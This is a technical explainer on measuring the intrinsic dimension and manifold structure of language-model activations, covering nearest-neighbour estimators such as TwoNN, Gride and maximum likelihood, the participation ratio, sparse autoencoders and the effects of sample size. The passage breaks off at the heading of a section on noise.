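# Estimating the intrinsic dimension and topology of neural network activations

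## What does it mean for activations to lie on a manifold?

A neural network turns every input into lists of numbers, and a collection of such lists is a set of points in a space of thousands of dimensions. Researchers in interpretability, the field that aims to explain how trained networks work, study how many coordinates it takes to locate a point on the set (its intrinsic dimension) and whether the set has loops, holes or separate pieces (its topology). Intrinsic-dimension estimators use the distances between neighbouring points. Researchers use persistent homology to look for loops and voids over a range of distances. Other methods start from sparse autoencoders, models that break each point into a few simple parts, and search for parts that belong together. Statistical tests check whether a candidate shape is one object or a combination of simpler ones.

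Much of this work assumes that the points lie on or near a manifold, which is roughly a smooth, possibly curved set of low dimension. The strength of this assumption depends on where the points came from.

### Activations and point clouds

A language model processes text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. At each layer, it computes one vector, called the activation, for every token position. In Llama-3.1-8B, an open-weight model from Meta that many of these studies use, the vector has 4,096 coordinates. The architecture sets this number, called the ambient dimension, so it doesn't show how the trained model uses the space.

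To build a point cloud, a researcher chooses a layer, a set of inputs and which token positions to keep, then runs the model on each input and records the activations. Schulte and Rügamer (2026), in *Rethinking Intrinsic Dimension Estimation in Neural Representations*, took 10,000 prompts from wikitext, a collection of Wikipedia articles, and kept the activation at the last token of each. In the models they used, each position receives information only from itself and earlier positions, so only the last has access to the whole prompt. The resulting cloud varies with everything that differs between the passages, including topic, syntax and final word.

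Keeping every token of a single prompt gives a different point cloud from keeping the last token of many prompts, and the two can behave differently in the same model. Schulte and Rügamer measured the average cosine similarity (the cosine of the angle between two vectors) among last-token activations from different prompts, and in Llama it stayed near 0.2 through the layers. Viswanathan and colleagues had earlier found the average rising across Llama's layers, but they compared tokens within one prompt, which share a context and which the model updates together.

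*Language Models Represent and Transform Concepts with Shared Geometry* (2026) studies a narrower cloud, the activations of one word in many contexts, so the spread reflects how context changes that word's activations. Bhalla, Fel and colleagues (2026), in *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?*, instead kept the context nearly fixed. They wrote templates, filled a slot in each with successive values of one concept (an age, a temperature, a day, a colour), and recorded activations at layer 19 of Llama-3.1-8B. They then projected each cloud onto its first few principal components, the directions along which it varies most, and saw smooth curved shapes. Colours, for example, lay along a paraboloid, with hue running around it.

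The wikitext cloud and the colour cloud can come from the same layer of the same model, but a dimension measured on one is not an estimate of the dimension of the other. *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (Lee, Canby and colleagues, 2026) similarly argues that a statement about how a network represents something is well defined only once it specifies the model, the location in the model, the feature and the dataset. One of its examples is a small model trained on records of the board game Othello. A linear probe, which is a simple classifier fitted to activations, could distinguish white stones from black with only 62 to 75 per cent accuracy. Accuracy rose to 99 per cent on the same model when the feature was changed to "my" stones versus "yours".

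### A circle in 4,096 dimensions

A manifold is a set that looks like flat space of some fixed dimension close to any of its points. A circle is a manifold because a short enough arc is almost a straight line. A figure eight is not, because four arms meet at its crossing however closely one looks.

Now place a circle in the activation space of Llama-3.1-8B:

$$x(\theta) = c + r\,(\cos\theta\; u + \sin\theta\; v)$$

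Here $c$ is the centre, $r$ the radius, and $u$ and $v$ are two perpendicular unit vectors with 4,096 coordinates each. The ambient dimension is 4,096. The intrinsic dimension is 1, since the single angle $\theta$ locates any point on the circle. The spanning dimension, meaning the dimension of the smallest flat subspace that contains the whole set, is 2, because the circle fills out the directions $u$ and $v$ and never leaves their plane. (The plane need not pass through the origin.)

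The spanning dimension can be much larger than the intrinsic dimension. Adding a smaller term $s\,(\cos 2\theta\; w_1 + \sin 2\theta\; w_2)$ in two new perpendicular directions bends the circle into a closed curve that no plane contains. One angle still locates every point, so the intrinsic dimension is still 1, but the spanning dimension is now 4. Terms in $3\theta$, $4\theta$ and so on each add two more to the spanning dimension, up to the dimension of the ambient space.

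Neuroscientists found activity on curved manifolds before interpretability researchers did. *Interpreting neural computations by examining intrinsic and embedding dimensionality of neural activity* (Jazayeri and Ostojic, 2021) describes recordings from head-direction cells in mice. The population activity formed a ring, and position on the ring tracked where the head pointed. The ring is one-dimensional, but it was twisted like an elastic band and so spanned many more flat dimensions. Language models can have a similar structure. According to *Linear Probes to Bayesian Manifolds* (2026), which summarises work by Kantamneni and Tegmark, three mid-sized models place integers on a generalised helix with periods 2, 5, 10 and 100. A single number locates a point on this curve, but the curve can span up to nine flat dimensions, one for the straight axis and two for each period.

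These names are not standard. Jazayeri and Ostojic call the spanning dimension the "embedding dimension", and in practice they count the principal components needed to reach some share of the variance, commonly 80 per cent. This count can be lower than the spanning dimension. In the warped circle above, with $r = 1$ and $s = 0.4$, the first two components hold 86 per cent of the variance, so the count is 2 although the spanning dimension is 4. Chris Olah, in Anthropic's informal research notes *Circuits Updates* (2024), warns against dismissing the remaining variance as noise, because the small components may be what puts points on the manifold at the right distances from each other.

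### What a finite sample can show

Researchers can't observe a manifold directly, because they have only a finite set of noisy points. A smooth curve can pass through all of those points, and so can a smooth surface. Strictly, the set itself has dimension zero. A sample can therefore support only a claim about a particular scale, such as that the points spread out like points on a circle over a certain range of distances.

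More data would not remove the problem for language models. Schulte and Rügamer observe that a model with a finite vocabulary has only countably many possible prompts, and so countably many possible activations at any layer. A countable set has dimension zero, so the exact dimension of a language model's activations is zero everywhere (the argument does not carry over to image models). This result is correct but uninformative. It is more useful to treat a reported dimension as the dimension of an idealised smooth set that the activations lie close to, and choosing this set involves judgement.

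The idealised set may also not be a single manifold. Images of different classes seem to occupy disconnected pieces, possibly of different dimensions, a structure researchers call a union of manifolds. For language models, *Manifold Bandits* (2026) cites work that favours "stratified" or piecewise manifolds over a single smooth one.

Researchers know that they use "manifold" loosely. Bhalla and colleagues concede in a footnote that the term is partly convention and "partly hope". They use it for curved, low-dimensional structures that representations empirically appear to lie on, and take the strict definition as a working assumption. *Language Models Represent and Transform Concepts with Shared Geometry* uses a looser definition, in which a "point-cloud manifold" is the set of a word's activations across contexts, with no test of smoothness.

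### Directions, superposition and sparse autoencoders

Curved structure is interesting partly because the standard picture has none. The linear representation hypothesis holds that a network represents features, meaning properties of the input such as "is written in French", as directions in activation space. In symbols, an activation is approximately a weighted sum,

$$h(x) \approx \sum_j \rho_j(x)\, w_j,$$

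where $w_j$ is the direction for feature $j$ and $\rho_j(x)$ measures how strongly input $x$ has that feature. The phrase has spread quickly. Lee and colleagues counted 11 new papers using it in 2023 and 447 in 2025, and found that many of them take the hypothesis as a premise for their methods and do not test it.

Engels, Michaud and colleagues (2024), in *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear*, split the linear representation hypothesis into two claims, that every feature lies along a one-dimensional line and that an activation is a sum of a few active features. They dispute only the first. For Olah, a representation is linear if features combine by addition and a stronger feature is a longer vector. A circle can meet both conditions. Each point on it then marks a ray from the origin (up to a constant shift), where the angle represents the meaning and the length represents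 the intensity. A curved feature can still be "linear" in this sense, so it is worth checking what an author means by the word.

Superposition means storing more features than there are dimensions. A space of 4,096 dimensions has at most 4,096 mutually perpendicular directions, so a network with more features than that has to let some directions overlap, and reading one feature then picks up traces of others. This works tolerably if few features are active at once. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026) gives a simple example in which two on/off features share one dimension, stored as $h = f_1 - f_2$. The value is positive when only the first is on and negative when only the second is on. The scheme fails only when both are on and cancel to zero. If each is on for 1 per cent of inputs, independently, that happens about once in 10,000 inputs. A decoder that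 treats positive and negative values separately then recovers about 99 per cent of the variance of each feature, while the best linear decoder recovers at most half, however rare the features are.

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) tries to undo superposition without knowing the features in advance. It encodes an activation $x$ into a long list of non-negative numbers $z$, most of them zero, and decodes that list back into an approximation $\hat{x}$:

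$$z = \mathrm{ReLU}(E x), \qquad \hat{x} = D z = \sum_{i=1}^{m} z_i\, d_i$$

ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero, and many SAEs also add constant offsets. Training adjusts the matrices $E$ and $D$ to keep $\lVert x - \hat{x} \rVert^2 + \lambda R(z)$ small, where $R(z)$ penalises having many non-zero entries and $\lambda$ sets the strength of the penalty. Each unit $i$, with its value $z_i$ and decoder direction $d_i$, is an SAE latent, and the directions together form the dictionary. Bhalla and colleagues trained SAEs on Llama-3.1-8B with 32,768 or 65,536 latents (8 or 16 times the ambient dimension), at sparsity settings from 64 to 256. The one-dimensional version of the hypothesis is built into the architecture, because every latent contributes a multiple of one fixed direction, whatever shape the underlying feature has.

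### The whole cloud and the single concept

Suppose a layer represents twenty cyclical concepts, each as a circle in its own plane, with all the planes perpendicular. If every input involves all twenty, with independent values, then it takes twenty angles to locate an activation, and the cloud has intrinsic dimension 20. If every input involves exactly one, the cloud is twenty separate circles and its intrinsic dimension is 1. The spanning dimension is 40 either way, and each concept is a circle either way. So the intrinsic dimension of the whole cloud tracks how concepts occur together in the chosen text, and neither 20 nor 1 reveals that there are twenty circles. (Bhalla and colleagues call the general model, a sum of points from a few active manifolds, an additive mixture of manifolds.)

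Studies often conflate these two targets because both are called the geometry of representations. An estimate on 10,000 Wikipedia prompts describes the whole cloud of activations, while a claim that a concept forms a circle or a sphere describes what *Sky sphere representation in language models* (2026) calls a feature manifold, a low-dimensional piece of activation space that corresponds to one concept. For position in the night sky, the paper finds that stars and constellations lie on a sphere in the activations of Mistral Large 2. *Linear Probes to Bayesian Manifolds* summarises a result of Modell and colleagues showing that if the map from a concept's values to their representations is continuous and one-to-one, the representation is a manifold with the same topology as the concept. A cyclical concept then gives a loop. The theorem does not describe the shape of the cloud that mixes this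 concept with thousands of others, and whether a trained network meets its conditions has to be tested.

The shape of a single concept's activations matters a lot for interpretability. Suppose a model represents the hours of the day on a circle, with noon opposite midnight. A direction pointing towards noon gives 9 a.m. and 3 p.m. the same reading, so no single direction recovers the hour and at least two are needed. A researcher who moves an activation in a straight line from midnight to noon also pushes it through the centre of the circle, which doesn't represent any hour. Bhalla and colleagues suggest that this is why steering a model with one SAE latent so often works badly, and that SAEs trained twice on the same data disagree because many different sets of directions cover one curve equally well. Both explanations are plausible, but they interpret other people's negative results and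 would need their own tests. The team's direct evidence is that interpolating between the average activations for neighbouring values, such as Wednesday and Thursday, changed the model's outputs smoothly. This supports continuity more than curvature, because the arc between close neighbours on a ring is almost a straight line.

Olah is less worried about the consequences. To detect or add one fixed meaning, such as "noon", someone can still use a single direction, the ray through that point on the circle, and he expects most existing work to adapt with little change. But there are infinitely many such rays, one through each point on the circle, and none is privileged, so any finite list of directions is partly an artefact of the method that produced it.

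An ordered circle in a plot of activations can have more than one explanation. Engels and colleagues found days of the week and months of the year arranged in order around circles, and took this as evidence of inherently two-dimensional features. *From Data Statistics to Feature Geometry* (2026) reports that such circles can also emerge when a network compresses and reconstructs features that are each one-dimensional, because of how those features correlate in the data.

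## How is a dimension read from the distances between neighbouring points?

As a ball around a data point grows, it takes in other points, and it does so faster in a set of higher dimension. On a curve, doubling the radius roughly doubles the number of points inside. On a surface the number goes up by a factor of four, and in a 20-dimensional set by a factor of $2^{20}$, about a million. For a cloud of $N$ points, the number within distance $r$ of a point $x$ is approximately

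$$n(r) \approx N\,\rho\,V_d\,r^d,$$

where $\rho$ is the density of the data near $x$, $V_d$ is the volume of a ball of radius 1 in $d$ dimensions, and $d$ is the dimension to estimate. The pointwise dimension at $x$ is the value that this exponent approaches as the ball shrinks.

Two counts are enough for a crude estimate. If 10 points lie within some distance of $x$ and 40 lie within twice that distance, doubling the distance has multiplied the count by 4, so $2^d = 4$ and $d = 2$. *A Survey of Dimension Estimation Methods* (Binnie, Dłotko and colleagues, 2025) describes a version of this idea from chaos theory, the correlation integral. It is the fraction of all pairs of points closer together than $\varepsilon$, and the slope of its logarithm against $\log \varepsilon$ estimates $d$.

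Counting the points inside a ball works poorly in high dimensions. In 20 dimensions, halving the ball's radius leaves about a millionth of its points, so the smaller ball is almost always empty. The estimators that researchers most often apply to neural networks instead use the exact distances to the nearest neighbours.

### The maximum-likelihood estimator

*Maximum Likelihood Estimation of Intrinsic Dimension* (Levina and Bickel, 2004) estimates $d$ as the value that makes the observed distances most probable. It assumes that the points near $x$ form a Poisson process of constant density, so the expected number of points in a region is proportional to its volume, and the counts in separate regions are independent.

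Write $\theta = N\rho V_d$, so that a ball of radius $r$ holds $\theta r^d$ points on average. As the ball grows, new points appear at the rate $\lambda(r) = \theta d\, r^{d-1}$. Suppose that $m$ neighbours lie within distance $R$, at distances $r_1, \dots, r_m$. The log-likelihood of this pattern adds up the log-rate at each distance where a point appeared and subtracts the total expected number:

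$$\ell(\theta, d) = \sum_{j=1}^{m} \log \lambda(r_j) - \int_0^R \lambda(r)\,dr = m\log\theta + m\log d + (d-1)\sum_{j=1}^{m}\log r_j - \theta R^d$$

For any fixed $d$, the best value of $\theta$ is $m/R^d$, which makes the expected number of points equal the observed number. Substituting it back removes the unknown density. Setting the derivative with respect to $d$ to zero then gives $m/d = \sum_j \log(R/r_j)$. In practice $R$ is usually the distance $r_k$ to the $k$-th nearest neighbour, which leaves $k-1$ points inside:

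$$\hat d_k(x) = \frac{k-1}{\log(r_k/r_1) + \log(r_k/r_2) + \dots + \log(r_k/r_{k-1})}$$

The formula makes sense because most of a ball's volume lies near its surface when the dimension is high. The outer tenth of the radius contains a tenth of the length on a line, but 88 per cent of the volume in 20 dimensions, since $0.9^{20} \approx 0.12$. Most neighbours in a high-dimensional set are therefore almost as far away as the $k$-th one, so the logarithms in the formula are small and their inverse, which estimates the dimension, is large.

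An estimate from a single point's neighbours is imprecise. Using $k-2$ in place of $k-1$ in the estimator removes the bias under ideal conditions and, as Binnie and colleagues report, leaves a variance of $d^2/(k-3)$. With $k = 20$ neighbours and a true dimension of 10, the standard deviation is about 2.4. Using more neighbours reduces the standard deviation, but requires the density to be constant and the set to be nearly flat over a larger ball.

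### TwoNN

Facco, d'Errico and colleagues (2017) introduced TwoNN in *Estimating the intrinsic dimension of datasets by a minimal neighborhood information*. This estimator uses only the ratio $\mu = r_2/r_1$ of the distances from a point to its second and first nearest neighbours.

The distribution of this ratio follows from a short argument. Suppose the second neighbour is at distance $r_2$. The first neighbour then lies at a uniformly random position inside the ball of radius $r_2$. The ratio exceeds $x$ if the first neighbour is closer than $r_2/x$, and the smaller ball of that radius takes up a share $(1/x)^d$ of the volume. So

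$$P(\mu > x) = x^{-d}, \qquad x \ge 1.$$

The density has cancelled, and so has the unit of distance, so multiplying every activation by ten leaves the estimate unchanged. The logarithm of $\mu$ follows an exponential distribution with mean $1/d$, and the maximum-likelihood estimate from all $N$ points is

$$\hat d = \frac{N}{\sum_{i=1}^{N} \log \mu_i}.$$

This is the Levina–Bickel formula with $k = 2$, pooled over the cloud. (Using $N-1$ in the numerator removes a small bias.)

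Facco and colleagues fitted the same law in a different way. They sorted the ratios, let $F$ be the fraction of ratios at or below each value, and plotted $-\log(1-F)$ against $\log \mu$. The points should fall on a straight line through the origin with slope $d$. The largest ratios can change the fitted slope a lot. In a test on 2,500 points from a 20-dimensional distribution with many outliers, the fit gave 6.05 with all the ratios and 22.16 without the top 10 per cent. On well-behaved data, the estimates hardly changed. A flat sheet rolled up in three dimensions gave 2.01 both times, and a 14-dimensional cube gave 14.09 and then 13.91. They dropped the top tenth in all their later tests. Two programs that implement "TwoNN" can therefore return somewhat different numbers for the same activations, depending on how they fit the law and whether they drop the largest ratios.

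In a typical result for a real network, *Twins* (2026) uses TwoNN to estimate an intrinsic dimension of about 15 for the features of SigLIP, an image encoder, which have 768 coordinates.

### How precise is the estimate?

Each log-ratio has mean $1/d$ and standard deviation $1/d$. The average of $N$ independent log-ratios therefore has a relative error of $1/\sqrt{N}$, and the standard error of the estimate is approximately

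$$\mathrm{SE}(\hat d) \approx \frac{d}{\sqrt{N}}.$$

For a dimension of 20, the standard error of the estimate is 0.2 with 10,000 points and 1 with 400. The relative error depends only on the number of points, so in theory a high dimension is no harder to measure than a low one.

A high estimate depends on tiny differences in distance. A mean log-ratio of 0.05 gives $d = 20$, with the second neighbour typically 5.1 per cent farther away than the first. A mean of 0.04 gives $d = 25$, with the second neighbour typically 4.1 per cent farther away. The same shift of 0.01 has little effect on the estimate for a low-dimensional set, where going from 0.50 to 0.49 moves it from 2 to 2.04. In general, a small shift of $\delta$ in the mean log-ratio moves the estimate by about $d^2\delta$. More data will average out random errors in the ratios, but it won't necessarily remove a systematic distortion.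 At $d = 20$, a distortion of one percentage point in the ratios changes the estimate by several dimensions.

In *Distributional Results for Model-Based Intrinsic Dimension Estimators*, Denti, Doimo and colleagues (2021) describe the same problem using the average ratio of the second neighbour's distance to the first's, which is $d/(d-1)$. As the dimension $d$ grows, this average tends to 1 and the spread of the ratios tends to zero, so the two neighbours are almost equally far away.

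### Gride and the choice of scale

TwoNN estimates dimension at the scale of the distance from a point to its second-nearest neighbour. To examine a larger scale with TwoNN, a researcher has to discard points so that the remaining ones are farther apart. *The generalized ratios intrinsic dimension estimator* (Denti, Doimo and colleagues, 2022) introduced Gride, which keeps every point and reaches larger scales by using more distant neighbours. It uses the ratio $\mu = r_{n_2}/r_{n_1}$ of a point's distances to two neighbours of any order, usually with $n_2 = 2n_1$.

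The argument for TwoNN extends to this case. Suppose the $l$-th neighbour is at distance $r_l$. The $l-1$ nearer neighbours lie at random inside that ball, and the ratio $r_l/r_{l-1}$ exceeds $x$ only if all of them are closer than $r_l/x$. This has probability $x^{-(l-1)d}$. The ratio that Gride uses is a product of such consecutive ratios, which are independent of each other, and multiplying them out gives the density

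$$f(\mu) = \frac{d\,(\mu^d - 1)^{n_2-n_1-1}}{B(n_2-n_1,\,n_1)\;\mu^{(n_2-1)d+1}}, \qquad \mu > 1,$$

where $B$ is the beta function, here just a normalising constant. With $n_1 = 1$ and $n_2 = 2$ this reduces to TwoNN. No formula gives the best $d$ directly, but the log-likelihood has a single peak, which a computer finds quickly. For large $n_1$ the answer is easy to approximate by hand. A ball with twice as many points has about twice the volume, so $\mu^d \approx 2$ and $d \approx \log 2/\log\mu$.

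Distant neighbours also give more information per point. The standard deviation of a single TwoNN log-ratio is as large as its mean, but for the log-ratio of the distances to the 32nd and 64th neighbours it is about 18 per cent of the mean. *An unsupervised tour through the hidden pathways of deep neural networks* (2025) plots the ratio's distribution for dimensions 1, 2, 5 and 10, and the curves overlap less as $n_1$ rises from 1 to 256.

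Denti and colleagues compared the two ways of enlarging the scale on 5,000 points from a noisy spiral in three dimensions. The spiral is a curve, so its true dimension is 1. TwoNN gave 2.99 on the full sample, because over the shortest distances the noise fills all three dimensions. On a subsample of five points it gave 1.71, with a confidence interval from 0.69 to 4.37. Gride used all the points, with the 750th and 1,500th neighbours, and gave 0.997, with an interval from 0.996 to 0.998. This estimate is close to the true value, but the interval is too narrow and excludes it, because each neighbourhood contained 30 per cent of the sample and the 5,000 ratios were therefore far from independent.

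Studies of language models choose the scale in different ways. Schulte and Rügamer averaged six Gride estimates for each layer, using pairs of neighbours from the first and second up to the 32nd and 64th. *Abstraction Induces the Brain Alignment of Language and Speech Models* (2026) selects a neighbour order for each model from a range where the estimate stays roughly constant. The two procedures can give different numbers for the same activations.

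A more recent method chooses the scale separately at every point. Di Noia, Macocco and colleagues (2026), in *Scale adaptive and robust intrinsic dimension estimation via optimal neighbourhood identification*, return to counting points in two concentric balls. If the inner radius is a fraction $\tau$ of the outer one, the inner ball should hold a share $\tau^d$ of the points, which gives

$$\hat d = \frac{\log\left(\sum_i k_{A,i} \,/ \sum_i k_{B,i}\right)}{\log \tau},$$

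where $k_{A,i}$ and $k_{B,i}$ are the inner and outer counts around point $i$. The method enlarges the outer ball until a statistical test detects a change in density. The test needs the volumes of balls, which depend on the unknown dimension, so the procedure starts from a TwoNN estimate and alternates between the two steps until the dimension settles. The user still has to choose how strict the test is, and so how much variation to treat as noise.

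### One estimate per point, or one for the whole cloud

The Levina–Bickel formula gives a local estimate of dimension for each point. These local estimates are useful in themselves. *Local Intrinsic Dimensionality, Entropy and Statistical Divergences* cites work that associates high local dimension with adversarial examples, which are inputs altered to fool a network. Most studies of activations, however, report a global estimate, one number for the whole cloud.

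Levina and Bickel took the ordinary average of the local estimates. MacKay and Ghahramani then pointed out, in a comment on the paper, that if all points share one dimension, maximum likelihood requires averaging the inverses:

$$\frac{1}{\hat d} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\frac{1}{\hat d_k(x_i)}$$

This amounts to pooling all the log-ratios before inverting once. Suppose the log-ratios average 0.04 around one point and 0.06 around another. The local estimates are 25 and 16.7, and their ordinary average is 20.8. Pooling first gives a mean log-ratio of 0.05 and a dimension of 20. The ordinary average is higher because underestimating a mean log-ratio raises the dimension by more than overestimating it by the same amount lowers it. With the $k-1$ formula and ideal data, the expected value of the ordinary average is too high by a factor of $(k-1)/(k-2)$. This makes it 6 per cent too high with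 20 neighbours, double the true dimension with three, and infinite with two.

The choice of average also matters if the dimension really differs from place to place. Suppose half the points lie on a 2-dimensional piece and half on a 10-dimensional piece. With perfect local estimates, the ordinary average is 6 and the inverse average is 3.3, but no part of the cloud has either dimension. The Hausdorff dimension, a standard mathematical definition for whole sets, is 10, the dimension of the highest-dimensional piece. Joshi, Bhatt and Modi (2025), in *Geometry of Decision Making in Language Models*, applied the maximum-likelihood estimator, TwoNN and Gride to 28 open-weight language models. They list both averages as options and assume that the activations come from a single manifold. If that assumption fails, it is hard to say what a global estimate refers to.

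A local estimate does not isolate a single concept either. In the earlier example where every input involves all twenty circular concepts, an activation's nearest neighbours differ from it in all twenty angles, so the local dimension is also 20.

### What the estimators assume

All three nearest-neighbour estimators assume that the density is constant across the neighbourhood, that the points are independent samples, and that the set is almost flat at that scale. TwoNN needs constant density only as far as the second neighbour, and Gride needs it as far as neighbour $n_2$. The constant-density and flatness conditions are easier to meet with a larger sample, but the sample size needed grows exponentially with the dimension.

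Even in good data the ratios are not fully independent, because two points can share neighbours and therefore distances. Denti and colleagues cite tests in which removing the shared neighbours hardly changed the estimates. The way researchers collect activations can cause more serious failures. If the same prompt appears twice, the distance to the nearest neighbour is zero and the ratio is undefined. Regular spacing also makes the estimate fail. If twelve points, one for each month, are equally spaced around a circle, each has two nearest neighbours at the same distance. Every ratio is then 1 and every log-ratio is 0, so TwoNN returns an infinite dimension, even though a circle is one-dimensional. A concept with seven or twelve values can't supply the random sample these estimators need unless the contexts add variation, and then the estimate includes the dimension of the contexts.

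Agreement among the three estimators is weak evidence that their assumptions hold, because a violation can cause errors in all three at once. *Abstraction Induces the Brain Alignment of Language and Speech Models* notes that Gride correlates highly with the other two, but all three model the neighbourhood as the same Poisson process. Schulte and Rügamer also prove that TwoNN and the maximum-likelihood estimator both target the pointwise dimension, as Gride does.

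Methods that use other information make a better check. In their survey, Binnie and colleagues sort estimators into those that look for a local flat approximation to the data, those that fit a probability distribution with $d$ as a parameter, and those that use topological or metric invariants, including some from persistent homology. DANCo, for example, uses the angles between neighbours as well as their distances. On the 20-dimensional data with outliers, Facco and colleagues got about 13 from DANCo and about 22 from TwoNN, although DANCo did slightly better on data with sharp boundaries. The survey's benchmark sets have intrinsic dimensions from 1 to 70 in spaces of at most 96 dimensions, so good performance on them does not guarantee good performance in a space of 4,096 dimensions. Binnie and colleagues also found that the best settings for one benchmark often don't carry over to others.

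### Principal components and the participation ratio

Linear measures start from the covariance matrix of the whole cloud. Its eigenvalues $\lambda_1 \ge \lambda_2 \ge \dots$ are the variances along the principal components. The count of principal components described earlier depends on a cut-off, such as 80 or 95 per cent of the variance. The participation ratio avoids the cut-off:

$$\mathrm{PR} = \frac{\left(\sum_i \lambda_i\right)^2}{\sum_i \lambda_i^2}$$

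If $m$ eigenvalues are equal and the rest are zero, the ratio is $m$. If one eigenvalue dominates, the ratio is close to 1.

On a circle with points spread at random around it, the two non-zero eigenvalues are equal, so the participation ratio is 2. The nearest neighbours of any point lie along a short, almost straight arc, so TwoNN gives 1, with a standard error of 0.03 for 1,000 points. The gap grows for a curve that winds through six dimensions:

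$$x(\theta) = (a_1\cos\theta,\; a_1\sin\theta,\; a_2\cos 2\theta,\; a_2\sin 2\theta,\; a_3\cos 3\theta,\; a_3\sin 3\theta)$$

When the amplitudes are equal, all six eigenvalues are equal and the participation ratio is 6, although the intrinsic dimension is still 1. The table compares two such curves with the circle and with a solid ball in six dimensions. The second column gives the value that TwoNN approaches with many noise-free, randomly sampled points.

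| Set | Intrinsic dimension | Components for 80% of variance | Components for 95% | Participation ratio | Spanning dimension |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Circle | 1 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Curve, amplitudes 1, 1, 1 | 1 | 5 | 6 | 6 | 6 |
| Curve, amplitudes 1, ½, ¼ | 1 | 3 | 4 | 3.2 | 6 |
| Solid ball in six dimensions | 6 | 5 | 6 | 6 | 6 |

The linear measures have the same values for the curve with equal amplitudes and the solid ball, and only the nearest-neighbour estimate distinguishes them. Although the curve has a low intrinsic dimension, compressing it to one linear coordinate would lose five-sixths of its variance. The participation ratio correctly describes how the variance spreads over linear directions, and TwoNN how many independent ways a point can move within the set.

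A linear measure such as the participation ratio can also be lower than the nearest-neighbour estimate. If random points densely fill a box 100 units long, 1 unit wide and 1 unit high, nearly all their variance lies along its length, so the participation ratio is 1.0004. But at distances well below 1 unit the points spread in three directions, so TwoNN gives approximately 3.

Local PCA runs principal component analysis on the neighbours of one point instead of the whole cloud. On a short arc of the winding curve, one eigenvalue is much larger than the others, so the method gives a dimension of 1, as TwoNN does. But local PCA needs larger neighbourhoods than TwoNN. A point and its $k$ neighbours span at most $k$ dimensions, so a 20-dimensional set requires at least 20 neighbours at each point.

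The result of local PCA also depends on which eigenvalues count as large. Suppose the local eigenvalues are 1, 0.5, 0.08 and 0.02. The estimated dimension is 2 if we count eigenvalues above a tenth of the largest, but 3 if we count those above a twentieth. If we instead keep enough of the largest eigenvalues to account for 90 per cent of the variance, the estimate is 2, but it rises to 3 at 95 per cent. Binnie and colleagues describe several other rules, including one that shuffles each coordinate separately to see how large the eigenvalues would be without any structure. They warn that the result can be very sensitive to the threshold.

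The way concepts combine also affects linear measures and nearest-neighbour estimates differently. For the twenty circles in perpendicular planes, the nearest-neighbour estimate depends on whether each input involves all of the concepts or only one. If the circles are the same size, the participation ratio is 40 in both cases, because the variance is spread equally over the same 40 directions.

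## How do sample size, noise and scale distort a dimension estimate?

A nearest-neighbour estimator works if a point's neighbours are close enough for the data around it to look flat and evenly spread. If $N$ points fill a cube of side 1 in $d$ dimensions, the spacing between neighbours is roughly $N^{-1/d}$. With 10,000 points, the spacing is 0.01 in two dimensions but 0.63 in 20 dimensions, where reducing it to 0.1 would take $10^{20}$ points.

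### Too few points

A ball of radius 0.63 centred anywhere in the cube extends outside it, because every point of the cube is within 0.5 of a face. Part of the ball therefore contains no data, and this empty fraction grows with the radius $r$. The number of points inside the ball then increases more slowly than $r^{20}$, so the estimated dimension is too low.

Eckmann and Ruelle worked out how high a dimension $N$ points can reveal, a result that *Estimating fractal dimensions* (2021) reviews. The $N$ points form about $N^2/2$ pairs. In a $d$-dimensional set, a share of about $\rho^d$ of those pairs are closer together than $\rho$ times the diameter of the set. The correlation integral needs at least one such pair, so $\rho^d N^2/2$ has to be at least 1. Ignoring the factor of 2, this gives

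$$d_{\max} \approx \frac{2\log N}{\log(1/\rho)}.$$

If points count as "close" when they are within a tenth of the data's diameter, 10,000 points are enough to detect a dimension of at most 8, and a dimension of 20 needs ten billion points. *An Amendment to the Fundamental Limits on Dimension Calculations* (Hong and Hong, 1994) proposed a stricter rule, $N > \sqrt2\,(27.5)^{d/2}$, under which 10,000 points are enough for only about 5 dimensions. Rules this strict may be too pessimistic. A similar rule from Tsonis and colleagues requires about 63,000 points for a dimension of 7, which *Estimating fractal dimensions* judges too high based on its own tests.

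TwoNN can still return an estimate of 20 from 10,000 points, because it uses whatever neighbour distances it finds, however large. This is consistent with the formula, whose limit rises to about 27 when $\rho = 0.5$. But a neighbourhood half as wide as the whole cloud is hardly local, so the estimate depends on the density staying constant across most of the data.

Schulte and Rügamer tested the two standard estimators, TwoNN and maximum likelihood with 20 neighbours, on simulated data. For each dimension they tested, they drew 20 samples of 5,000 points uniformly from a ball of that dimension. Both estimators fell further below the true dimension as it increased, and changing the number of neighbours didn't remove the bias. For a 50-dimensional ball, a rough calculation from the geometry gives a TwoNN estimate of about 34. The estimates stayed nearly the same when they placed a 50-dimensional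 ball in spaces of different ambient dimension.

Many studies therefore describe their estimates as lower bounds. That is reasonable if undersampling is the only error, but noise pushes estimates up. The bias also depends on $N$, so two clouds with the same dimension can get different estimates because one has more points. A fair comparison requires equal sample sizes, at a minimum.

### Using all the distances

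Erba, Gherardi and Rotondo (2019) say in *Intrinsic dimension estimation for locally undersampled data* that neighbour methods start to fail at around 10 dimensions. Their alternative uses the distances between all pairs of points. Small distances are rare in high dimensions, but 100 points give 4,950 pairs, most of them at intermediate distances.

Those distances depend on the dimension in a known way if the data spread equally in all directions. The method subtracts the average point and scales every point to length 1, which puts the data on a sphere. Two random points on a high-dimensional sphere are nearly perpendicular, so the distance between them is close to $\sqrt2$. Its standard deviation is about $0.7/\sqrt d$ in $d$ dimensions, or 0.16 in 20 dimensions and 0.07 in 100. The share of pairs within distance $r$ therefore rises in an S-shaped curve around $\sqrt2$, and the curve is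 steeper in higher dimensions. The estimator fits the exact formula for this curve to the observed one and adds 1 for the dimension lost by scaling. On flat cubes with up to 1,000 dimensions, Erba and colleagues report an error of about 1 per cent with only 100 points.

The drawback is that the method assumes equal spread in all directions. On a circle it returns 2, the spanning dimension, because it finds a one-dimensional sphere and adds 1. When the data have more variance in some directions than others, the estimate should be close to the participation ratio (PR), because for centred points of equal length the variance of the cosine between two random points is exactly $1/\mathrm{PR}$. So the method is accurate with few samples partly because it measures something easier to estimate than the dimension of a curved set.

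Erba and colleagues handle curvature by applying the same fit to the neighbours of one point at a time. For a curved six-dimensional set in 12-dimensional space, their method estimated a dimension of about 5.9, while DANCo estimated 6.9. Their estimate is the smallest stable value across neighbourhoods, a rule they call a heuristic.

### Noise, and why more data can hurt

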